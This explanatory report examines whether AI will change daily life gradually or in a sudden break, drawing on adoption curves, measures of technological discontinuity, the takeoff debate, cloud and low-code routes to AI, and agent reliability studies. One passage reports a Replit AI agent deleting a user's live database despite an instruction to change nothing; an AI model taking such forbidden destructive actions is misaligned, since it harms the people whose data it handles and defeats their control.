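# Gradual or sudden: how AI enters ordinary life, and what the difference means for governance

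## What "gradual" and "watershed" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches most people through products such as a chatbot on a phone, an assistant in the word processor they already had, or a service that their employer rents over the internet. Many of these products use general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program and analyse images without a separate program for each job. People who study the spread of AI disagree about how it will change ordinary life. Some expect gradual change, with AI arriving step by step, as electricity did, while households, firms and laws adjust. Others expect a watershed, a single, datable change after which people organise ordinary life differently.

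Whether change is gradual or a watershed matters to regulators. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Gradual change makes the dilemma easier, because regulators can use each year's experience to correct the rules before the stakes grow much, provided that somebody is watching, whereas a watershed makes it harder, because the evidence and the harm arrive together. Bengio and colleagues do not predict which will happen. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

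### Four layers

Progress in AI can mean several things. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it. Public release is when, and on what terms, a developer lets outsiders use the system. Adoption is a person, team or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society. Effects on daily life are the resulting changes at work, at school, in the clinic or at home. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, similarly distinguish invention (new methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption and diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

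Each layer changes in a different way. Capability tends to rise in jumps, when a developer finishes a new model. Release is one company's decision and can happen in an afternoon. Adoption consists of millions of separate decisions, and effects on daily life depend on adopters changing what they do.

For a tenant who faces eviction and needs a lawyer, the layers can change at different times. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam. If the model before it failed, capability as measured by the exam jumped. Release jumped too, since any paying subscriber could show the model an eviction notice on launch day. But the next morning, a local lawyer still had the same files, the same court deadlines and the same duty to answer for whatever she signed. She might take a year to decide whether to use the model. The tenant's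 experience of getting legal help changes only when enough lawyers, courts and advice centres have changed how they work.

Part of the jump also came from what the exam tests. According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the exam rewards recall of subject knowledge, at which language models excel, while preparing a legal filing calls for judgments on which reasonable people differ.

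Adoption can also jump while capability improves steadily. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, adopting a technology usually becomes worthwhile once it crosses some threshold of usefulness, and its local contribution to productivity then comes quickly and soon ends. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes a related argument about the whole economy, that AI could improve slowly in technical terms and barely affect output until it was about to transform it, so the abrupt change would appear first in the economic figures.

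### Smooth and slow are different things

Continuity and speed are separate properties of a curve. A curve is continuous, as the term is used here, when each point lies about where the earlier points would lead one to expect. Speed is how far the curve climbs in a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest. The face is continuous because every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but it is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

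The post concerns a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The forecast is about what AI could do, and firms would still have to fit the systems to particular tasks. It does not require a sudden jump at any point, but the whole process would take only about four years, roughly one term of most parliaments.

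Recent history is similar in some ways. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that in about three years AI went from failing at sums to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. It adds that people who argue about intelligence explosions don't count this as one, since progress stayed on a steep trend.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology often traces an S: a long flat start, a steep middle, a levelling off. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

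A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The midpoint m is the time at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, r sets the pace, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The curve follows from assuming that new adoption at any moment is proportional both to the number of users, from whom others learn about the technology, and to the room left below the ceiling. Adoption is therefore slow at the start, when there are few users to learn from, and slow again near the end, when few people are left to persuade.

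Take an invented product with a ceiling of 80% of adults, a pace of 1 per year and a midpoint in year 6.

| Year | Share of adults using it | Gain over the previous year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 9.5% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 21.5% | 12.0 |
| 6 | 40.0% | 18.5 |
| 7 | 58.5% | 18.5 |
| 8 | 70.5% | 12.0 |
| 9 | 76.2% | 5.7 |
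| 10 | 78.6% | 2.4 |

After three years, fewer than 4% of adults use the product, and a journalist might reasonably call it niche. Between year 4 and year 8, another 61% of adults take it up. People who live through those years will probably remember a sudden break, even though the pace r is 1 throughout. Commentators can also read the same year in opposite ways. In year 6 the number of users grows by 86%, down from 126% the year before, which sounds like a slowdown, but the gain in percentage points is the largest so far.

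The formula is much better at describing a finished curve than at predicting an unfinished one. A product with a ceiling of only 8% could have shown 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.3% in its first three readings, and no ordinary survey can tell 1.3% from 1.4%. Real ceilings also move as products improve and prices fall. The curve counts users but does not measure intensity of use, meaning how often and for how much of their work people use the product.

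### Measuring a break

To call something a break, one needs a trend for it to break from. A discontinuity is a change much larger than the previous trend predicts for the time it took, and the usual way of putting a number on it comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project that its researchers last substantially updated in 2020. They wanted to know whether AI was likely to leap ahead of its trend on the way to human-level ability, so they went looking for leaps in the history of other technologies. Their measure is the size of the step divided by the yearly progress before it, less the time that actually went by:

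discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts ignored discontinuities of less than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" only if, in a researcher's judgment, the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend.

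Because of the subtraction, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once scores zero, though people at the time would have called the change sudden. Similarly, if a company kept a system to itself for two years and then released it, a chart of capability by date of development would show nothing unusual, but the public would see two years of progress at once.

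By this measure, the invented product above has no break, even in the steep middle. With the crudest extrapolation, a straight line through all the earlier readings, its biggest discontinuity is about four years, in year 5. That discontinuity disappears with exponential extrapolation, which suits early growth better. But poor data can create a discontinuity, which is why the "robust" label is needed. If surveys existed only for years 0, 1 and 6, a straight line through the two early readings would rise by a third of a point a year, and the 40% in year 6 would count as a discontinuity of about 112 years. The choice of trend matters even with good data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against linear or exponential trends and none against a hyperbolic one.

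AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Whether a technology produces a jump also depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. Penicillin produced no ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. Taipei 101 produced a 13-year discontinuity in the height of buildings, but presumably changed few people's daily routine. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group wrote that it had seen no argument that justified thinking a large discontinuity more likely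 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can) than the very low base rate for all technologies. It added that many thinkers disagree and that it regards the question as open.

### The takeoff dispute

Much of the vocabulary comes from an older argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and pull away from human ability. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano revived some of the economist Robin Hanson's arguments in an essay called *Takeoff Speeds* and defended what people then called slow takeoff. His test for it, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces, was that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already show up in economic growth.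 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, led the opposing side, which expected a sudden and probably catastrophic change. Its favourite precedent was evolution, in which apes differed rather little until one species appeared that could build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The labels were confusing, because a "slow" takeoff could be over in a few years and would have AI changing the world earlier than a "fast" one. Writers therefore began to speak of continuous and discontinuous progress, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* records, and OpenAI later moved from expecting one decisive moment to expecting a series of steps.

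### Two expectations

The current disagreement covers more than laboratories. One side sees AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, with uses across the whole economy. On this view the effects may be enormous but take decades because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people and organisations change their habits slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) deny that "normal" means mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds to the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is some future discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

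The other side expects a sudden break. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides this position into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

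Someone could accept the claim about automated AI research and still reject the claim about rapid transformation, and much of the disagreement is about how AI capability affects daily life. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of its own AI research its models do, Narayanan predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no discontinuity, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. Those who expect a rupture think sufficiently capable systems would not have to wait for people to do that work.

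*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes both expectations and offers five tests for telling them apart. Do simple models of scaling still predict how well new systems perform? Are systems materially improving their own training or deployment without human oversight? Do audits and incident reports reduce harm, or does harm grow faster than oversight? Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress? Do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or does AI overwhelm them within months? Makrehchi sees signs of both patterns and thinks that most present uses fit the gradual one, with the danger of rupture concentrated in extreme cases. The answers need not all fit the same pattern. The questions about scaling, self-improvement and resources concern capability and the other two concern society, so capability could depart from its trend while courts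 and schools kept adapting at their usual pace.

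## How AI reaches people through cloud services, low-code tools and existing software

How quickly courts, schools and firms adapt to AI depends partly on how it reaches them, which is mostly by three routes. A cloud AI service is a model that a company runs on its own computers and rents out over the internet. A low-code tool lets people without programming training build applications, often with AI inside. Embedded AI means AI features added to a product people already use for another purpose. The routes often overlap. For example, a word processor's AI feature may run on a rented model. The routes differ in who must make a decision before the AI is used and in how much of the change outsiders can see.

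### Renting a model

A hypothetical travel insurer lets customers report lost luggage through an app. One customer sends the message "My suitcase never arrived in Lisbon."

1. The app passes the sentence to the insurer's server, which looks up the customer's policy.
2. The server assembles a longer text from the customer's sentence, the relevant policy terms and some instructions that the customer never sees, such as an order to ask for the baggage receipt and promise nothing.
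3. The server sends this text to the model's provider through an application programming interface (API), a fixed address and format through which one program requests work from another. A secret key attached to the request identifies the insurer's account.
4. The provider's system checks the key and forwards the text to a machine in a data centre. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a reply one token at a time.
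5. The provider's system counts the tokens that went in and came out, adds the cost to the insurer's bill and returns the reply.
6. The insurer's server checks the reply, perhaps for forbidden phrases, stores a copy and sends it to the phone.

The exchange usually takes a few seconds. The customer sees a message with the insurer's branding and may not know that a model wrote it. The insurer, as the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), can read every request and reply but cannot inspect the model. The provider holds the text and the account details but doesn't learn whether the insurer paid the claim.

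What renting removes is the large purchase at the start. Before the mid-2000s, according to Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, computing power on the scale that AI needs was beyond all but the largest and most technically advanced firms. Cloud services turned a high fixed cost into a variable one. Suppose the provider charges $2 for a million tokens going in and $10 for a million coming out, and each luggage exchange takes 1,500 in and 300 out. The exchange costs 0.6 cents, and an insurer with 2,000 claims a month pays $12. Suppose also that buying suitable machines would cost $200,000, and that running them would cost 0.1 cents per exchange. Renting stays cheaper until the number of exchanges, n, reaches

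n = F / (p − c)

where F is the purchase cost, p the rental price per exchange and c the owner's running cost per exchange. With these figures n is 40 million, or more than 1,600 years of lost luggage.

A product manager can approve a bill of $12 a month without asking the board, and can cancel it just as easily. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud services and firm growth, cites research in which firms that rent these services can expand and shrink their operations with less risk, with the clearest gains among younger firms. The drawback, as Zolas and colleagues note, is a less tailored product.

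Researchers often describe cloud use as a step on the way to AI. There is strong evidence that the two go together, but weaker evidence that cloud comes first. Zolas and colleagues analysed a compulsory US Census Bureau survey sent to about 850,000 firms in 2018. About 78% of firms that performed any IT function bought at least one cloud service when missing answers are estimated (54% when they are not), while only 6.6% used any form of AI. Firms that used AI or another advanced technology, such as robotics, almost always bought cloud services too. The researchers saw a hierarchy in which firms first digitise their information, then rent computing, then adopt the advanced technologies.

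That reading is plausible, but a single survey doesn't show when each firm got the technologies it has. Since 78% of firms already bought cloud services, most AI users would have been cloud customers even if the two were unrelated. Firm size could also explain some of the overlap, because larger firms were more likely both to buy cloud services and to use or test AI. The share using or testing AI rose from 5.3% among the smallest firms to 62.5% among those with 10,000 or more employees.

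A working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Digital Technology Diffusion in the Age of AI*, extends the comparison to 15 countries. For each country and year, it maps a network that links two technologies when the same firm used both. Cloud computing and software for managing customers and business processes were near the centre, and the paper calls them enablers of the more advanced technologies. But most of the surveys it draws on use a new sample of firms each time and record which technologies firms use, not when they first adopted them, so they too provide little evidence about the order of adoption.

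A French study by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini looked at what firms that first adopted AI in 2020 had been doing in 2018. According to the summary in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), the predictors of adoption were data security systems, IT training and the collection of customer information through a website. The summary does not list cloud services among them.

Across the European Union as a whole, cloud services spread earlier than AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 17.8% of enterprises paid for cloud services in 2014 and 52.7% in 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. Enterprises' use of AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. These totals don't show whether the same firms adopted both. Of the enterprises that paid for cloud services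 in 2025, 85.2% used them for e-mail, which gives a firm a cloud account and gets it used to renting software but does little to prepare its records for AI.

Zolas and colleagues also found that cheap rented computing had not yet helped small firms much. They suspected that small firms had too little data for machine learning to be worth the trouble. Rented general-purpose models reduce this problem because the provider has already trained them on other people's data. According to Entnerd's *OECD Study*, a report on a 2026 OECD survey, 61% of small and medium-sized firms use at least one AI-enabled application, many of them off-the-shelf tools for marketing, writing and administration. Most of these firms are still at an early stage of adoption.

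Cloud providers can see much of how their customers use AI, but little of this is visible to outsiders. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) analysed API traffic to Anthropic's own model, Claude, by type of task and found that business customers mainly used it for work typical of the information sector, such as software. The figures cover only one provider's customers, and the provider chose what to publish. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes combining such records across companies. Since the large providers already count tokens for billing, they could report anonymous totals by industry and region, and a public body could convert them into a common unit. Such an index would measure how intensively people use AI, which a yes-or-no survey question leaves out. It would not measure the value of the output, since a long, useless report takes more tokens than a short, correct diagnosis.

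### Building without programmers

With a low-code tool, the person who decides is often the person who will use the result. These tools replace most written code with menus and diagrams. A user picks an event, such as the arrival of an e-mail, and attaches actions to it. Many of these tools can now draft the chain of actions from a description in ordinary language.

Ines, an invented administrator, handles supplier invoices at a firm of 60 people. The firm's office subscription already includes an automation tool. One afternoon she builds a workflow in which an AI step reads each invoice that arrives by e-mail and picks out the supplier and the amount. If the amount is below €500, the workflow marks the invoice as approved for payment. Otherwise, it forwards the invoice to the finance manager. Ines tries it on three old invoices and switches it on.

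Nobody approved the workflow, because Ines made no purchase for a budget holder to sign off on and installed no software for the IT department to consider. The workflow runs under her login, so it can open whatever she can. It saves her perhaps an hour a day, and her colleagues notice only that suppliers complain less.

Some months later, a new supplier writes an amount as €1.250,00, the usual style in much of Europe. The AI step reads it as €1.25 and the workflow approves it, so the finance manager never sees an invoice she should have reviewed. When Ines changes jobs, the IT department closes her account, which stops the workflow. Nobody left at the firm knows why invoices are piling up.

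Professional programmers also make mistakes with decimal points, but a software project in a well-run firm usually has a written specification, a test record and a second person who has read the code. Ines's firm has none of these. Low-code tools let people build software without programming skill, but don't teach them the habits that programmers learn alongside it.

In 2021, the security company UpGuard found that 47 organisations had exposed about 38 million records through websites built with Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code product. Some records came from Covid-19 contact tracing, and others held job applicants' social security numbers. The builders had turned on a data feed but not the separate setting that limited who could read it. Microsoft later changed the default so that new sites restricted access. The organisations included state governments, an airline and Microsoft itself,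 so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. No AI was involved, but one product's default setting led dozens of organisations to make the same mistake.

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had instructed it to change nothing. Replit apologised and separated test databases from live ones, a precaution that a professional team would normally have taken before starting work.

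Two incidents cannot show how often such tools fail, and official statistics offer little help. The 2018 Census module asked about digital records, cloud services and a list of advanced technologies, and the OECD's comparison covers AI, robotics, cloud computing and several kinds of business software, but neither has a category for low-code tools. The usual growth figures come from companies that sell the tools or advise buyers, and even a count of active users would not show how many workflows like Ines's run without a second person checking them.

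There is better evidence on the broader habit of workers taking up AI on their own initiative. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany between July and December 2024 for *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. The sample was designed to represent the workforce, and the interviews were independent of employers. Of those surveyed, 64% used AI tools at work at least occasionally, and about 20% used them often or always. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main tool. Surveys of German firms, by contrast, typically put AI use at 10% to 27%.

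Arntz and colleagues call the two patterns formal and informal adoption. Adoption is informal when the employee's most important AI tool did not come from the employer, who may have encouraged its use, tolerated it or not known about it. The share of German employees who use AI against their employer's rules could therefore be far smaller than the share of informal users.

Among formal users, whose employer had introduced their main AI tool, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of informal users. Text tools such as ChatGPT were common in both groups, but about half of formal users worked with tools that produce diagnoses or analyses, against 30% of informal users. Formal users also received more training, reported larger gains in productivity and faced more supervision by AI. These differences suggest that much of the informal use was light. They don't prove that an official launch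 makes people use AI more, because employers may introduce tools where they are most useful.

American figures also show a gap, though a narrower one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. TinyFish, a technology vendor that summarised the paper, puts the share of firms with worker use but no adoption by the firm at 6.8%. It warns that this figure does not measure unauthorised use, because the two questions cover different periods and one person answers both for the firm. That person may well not know that a colleague uses a chatbot.

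If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot account, the complaint leaves the firm's systems under terms that the employee accepted and the firm never read. The firm cannot check later what the employee sent or whether a reply shaped a decision. But informal use costs the firm almost nothing and lets people find out which tasks AI helps with. Arntz and colleagues attribute the breadth and speed of AI adoption to informal use, and its depth to formal adoption. A ban might reduce the leaks, but it might also lead employees to stop mentioning that they use AI.

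### Features that arrive in an update

Embedded AI requires even less effort from users. Software subscribers have usually already agreed that the supplier may change the product. The supplier can include the code for a new feature in an ordinary update, leave it inactive, and turn it on weeks later by changing a setting on its own servers. The next time customers open the program, they see a button for summarising the document. They did not buy the feature or knowingly install it, and they may not have read an announcement about it. An IT department may be able to turn the feature off if someone there knows about it.

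When AI is added to existing software, the supplier decides, and can do so for every customer at once. Customers do not have to find, buy or learn a new product. Users may see a new button or nothing at all, as when a bank changes how it flags suspicious payments.

Software companies sometimes raise prices when they add AI to existing products. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over Copilot, the AI assistant Microsoft had added to its household office subscriptions while raising their price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them to accept the more expensive plan or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep the old plan at the old price. These customers formally had a choice, but on the regulator's account, many would have paid for AI by letting their subscriptions renew.

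The best-known evidence on how people experience embedded AI is a survey by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. The survey covered 3,975 American adults online between 26 November and 4 December 2024, with a margin of sampling error of 2.6 percentage points, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, published by Gallup, reports that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not and 14% were unsure. In the same week, 99% had used at least one of the six kinds of AI-enabled product covered by the survey.

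| Product | Share of US adults who used it in the past week |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasting apps or websites | 87% |
| Streaming services | 83% |
| Online shopping apps or websites | 82% |
| Social media platforms | 81% |
| Navigation apps or websites | 81% |
| Personal virtual assistants, such as Siri or Alexa | 50% |

The widely quoted finding that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI combines the 50% who said they didn't use it with the 14% who were unsure. The figure depends heavily on the definition. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is broad enough to include a weather app. Someone who used a weather app and answered no was wrong by Gallup's definition, but may have been right by her own if she took AI to mean something that holds a conversation. Maese told Axios that people were confused about what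 is "just a computer program" and what is truly AI, a distinction that people who write definitions of AI also find difficult.

The survey also covered whole products, so its results do not show whether an AI feature affected what a particular person saw. The 99% is best read as a measure of exposure to products that contain some AI, most of which people had been using for years. It does not mean that nearly everyone had chosen to use AI.

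Of the people who said that they had not used an AI-enabled product, 35% had used a personal virtual assistant that week. This result is harder to attribute to differing definitions of AI, because these assistants answer spoken questions, which is close to the popular idea of AI. People can apparently fail to recognise AI in products they are used to. In the German employee survey, conducted in the same half-year, 79% of respondents felt able to explain at least to some extent what AI is, so a general idea of AI may not help people much to spot it inside a familiar product.

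Later work has found the same problem in workplace surveys. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that workers may not know that their specialised software contains AI, so surveys of them can underestimate how far it has spread. Gallup has since moved to asking employees each quarter how often they use AI, but the answers still depend on employees recognising it. By the end of 2025, according to Brookings, nearly 26% used it daily or several times a week.

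Spending records are no better at capturing embedded AI. If a supplier adds an assistant to an office suite without changing the price, the customer's accounts show the same payment as last year. Brookings observes that price statistics should treat the improvement as a fall in price, but that software price measures are often too coarse or too slow to do so. The national accounts may show nothing even when the supplier knows how many people have used the assistant.

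### Small decisions, few records, few suppliers

All three routes break adoption into decisions too small to attract attention. The insurer's manager approves a $12 bill, Ines spends an afternoon choosing options from a menu, and a supplier's employee changes a setting. Millions of such decisions could easily add up to a smooth adoption curve, even though no institution asked whether it wanted to depend on AI.

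The records that might show this are limited, and some may become less detailed. In 2025, the US Census Bureau proposed to drop the detailed question on software spending from its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) asked the bureau to keep one software item and add another for AI, including subscriptions and payments for API use. The foundation, a think tank advocating for this change, acknowledged that firms may find it increasingly hard to say which part of a software bill paid for AI as suppliers build it into existing products. The new item might then produce precise figures that are a poor measure of AI spending.

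The small decisions also involve the same few companies. The insurer's app, Ines's workflow and the button in the word processor may all send their text to the same model. Developing the most capable models takes so much money and computing power that few companies attempt it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than half of what the world spends on rented computing infrastructure. An accounting software supplier might run one company's model on another company's machines, and its customers would have no reason to know about either.

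Shared suppliers make failures happen at the same time, even when they do not make them more common. If 1,000 insurers each have a system that fails one day in a hundred, and the systems fail independently, about ten insurers have trouble on a typical day and the other insurers' customers notice nothing. If all 1,000 rent the same model, they all have trouble on the same day and none do on the other 99. Both cases average ten failures a day, and each insurer still has one bad day in a hundred, so no insurer could discover the danger by studying its own history.

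Something like the hundredth day has already happened in cloud computing. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services as different as the messaging apps Snapchat and Signal and the British bank Lloyds. Most of their users had not chosen to rely on Amazon for these services. Wrong answers from an AI model can spread in the same way, but without an outage to alert anyone. If a provider replaces a model with a version that misreads European decimals, every workflow that relies on it starts to misread them.

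Having few suppliers does bring advantages. A provider that corrects the decimal error corrects it for everyone, whereas 1,000 separate systems would each need repair. The token index that Brookings proposes is practical only because a handful of companies meter most token use. A small firm's data and software are also probably safer on a large provider's well-guarded machines than on a neglected server of its own.

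How hard it is to leave a provider depends a good deal on the route. The insurer could, in principle, switch its software to another company's API, rewrite the hidden instructions and test the new replies, which might take a few weeks. It could also run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, if it were willing to pay the fixed costs that it avoided by renting. Ines's firm would find leaving much harder, because its e-mail, its documents and her workflow all come with the same subscription.

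## Why adoption takes longer than invention

Ines built her invoice workflow in an afternoon, but her firm pays suppliers much as it did before, and someone still checks each invoice. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They attribute most of that delay to the slow reorganization of this kind of work.

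They distinguish four stages, from invention to diffusion. Each has its own speed limit, and faster progress at one stage does not raise the limit at the next. Even if researchers could speed up invention without bound, the later stages would still limit how quickly AI spreads. The limits below come from the essay, and the examples and measures come from slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

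| Stage | What limits its speed | Example in software | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Application (building products) | The need to learn from real use, where errors are costly | AI code editors | Trials of how much a tool helps professionals |
| Adoption | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
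| Diffusion | Changes to organisations, professional norms and law | Software tailored to each team | Economic indicators |

The prediction that AI will take decades to enter ordinary life rests mainly on slow diffusion. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that diffusion had not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI early. Some institutions barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not updating it are obvious.

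They also doubt that automation will arrive in one wave. Once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. By the time firms had installed an AI system that could do every valuable task of 2025, the valuable tasks might therefore have changed. This argument depends on people finding new work faster than AI learns it, which is disputed.

### Errors that testing misses

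Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, offered a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

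The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this is a strong sign of sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it. On the ward, the tool had to give its warning before the doctor noticed anything, so there was no prescription yet.

A hospital can catch an AI tool's errors by running the tool alongside its doctors and comparing the results. If it needs 100 cases of sepsis for a fair comparison and sees two a week, the trial takes almost a year, however quickly the supplier can produce a better model.

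Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques with few variables, and none uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, since people find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail. Regulators enforce some of this caution, and the two accept that the rules may already be too burdensome in places. But simple models may also predict human behaviour about as well as complex ones, in which case organisations lost little by keeping them. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research into what causes the lag.

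### Capability and reliability

AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files, face a similar limit even in unregulated uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often an agent succeeds from how dependable it is. It measures dependability by whether the agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can predict when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures harmless.

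Their measure of consistent outcomes is

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two agents both have 70% accuracy. One solves the same seven tasks out of ten every time and always fails the other three, so each p is either 1 or 0 and C is 1. The other has a 70% chance on every task, so C is only 0.16. A firm could give the first agent the seven kinds of task it does well and keep the rest for its staff. With the second, somebody has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan and his colleagues looked into distinguishes the two.

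Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service. *New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of an earlier round with 14 models, describes the method. The team ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Most models coped with crashed servers but did much worse when the same instruction was reworded. On one benchmark, most did no better than chance at telling their successes from their failures.

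Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but Narayanan says reliability gained only five or ten percentage points. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page for the project reports moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor were testing an idea they already held. They and their colleagues fixed the list of measures before the experiments so that their expectations would not shape it. But they also designed the measures so that better accuracy would not automatically raise the score, so a lag between accuracy and the score is partly a result of how they defined the score.

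Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think agents doing high-stakes work unattended need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unpredictable errors stop mattering. If a firm handled 1,000 invoices a week, an agent that was right 99% of the time would get ten wrong every week. At 99.999%, it would get one wrong about every two years.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of an organisation's knowledge is also only in its employees' heads. Ines's finance manager may know that one supplier always bills twice in December, but no model can have learned this from text if nobody has written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers cannot learn a trade once and then sell the result everywhere. Each sector, and for complex work perhaps each organisation, has to go through the cycle of trying a system, seeing it fail and correcting it. Privacy law and commercial caution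 limit how much organisations can share.

That cycle is slower when errors are dangerous, as they are in driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the software. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up each round.

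### Electric power in factories built for steam

The best-known case of slow reorganisation is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, dynamos (electric generators) were, in David's phrase, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through a system of shafts, gears and belts. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electricity became available, owners replaced the steam engine but kept everything else, including the layout, so they gained little.

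Unlike steam power, electric power can go wherever a wire can go. Factories became much more productive only when owners took advantage of this and arranged the machines in the order in which a product passed through them. That meant new floor plans and new ways of controlling production. Workers had more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train differently. Industries learned what worked by experimenting. Narayanan compares the disappointing first stage, before these changes, with the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees in offices that otherwise stay the same.

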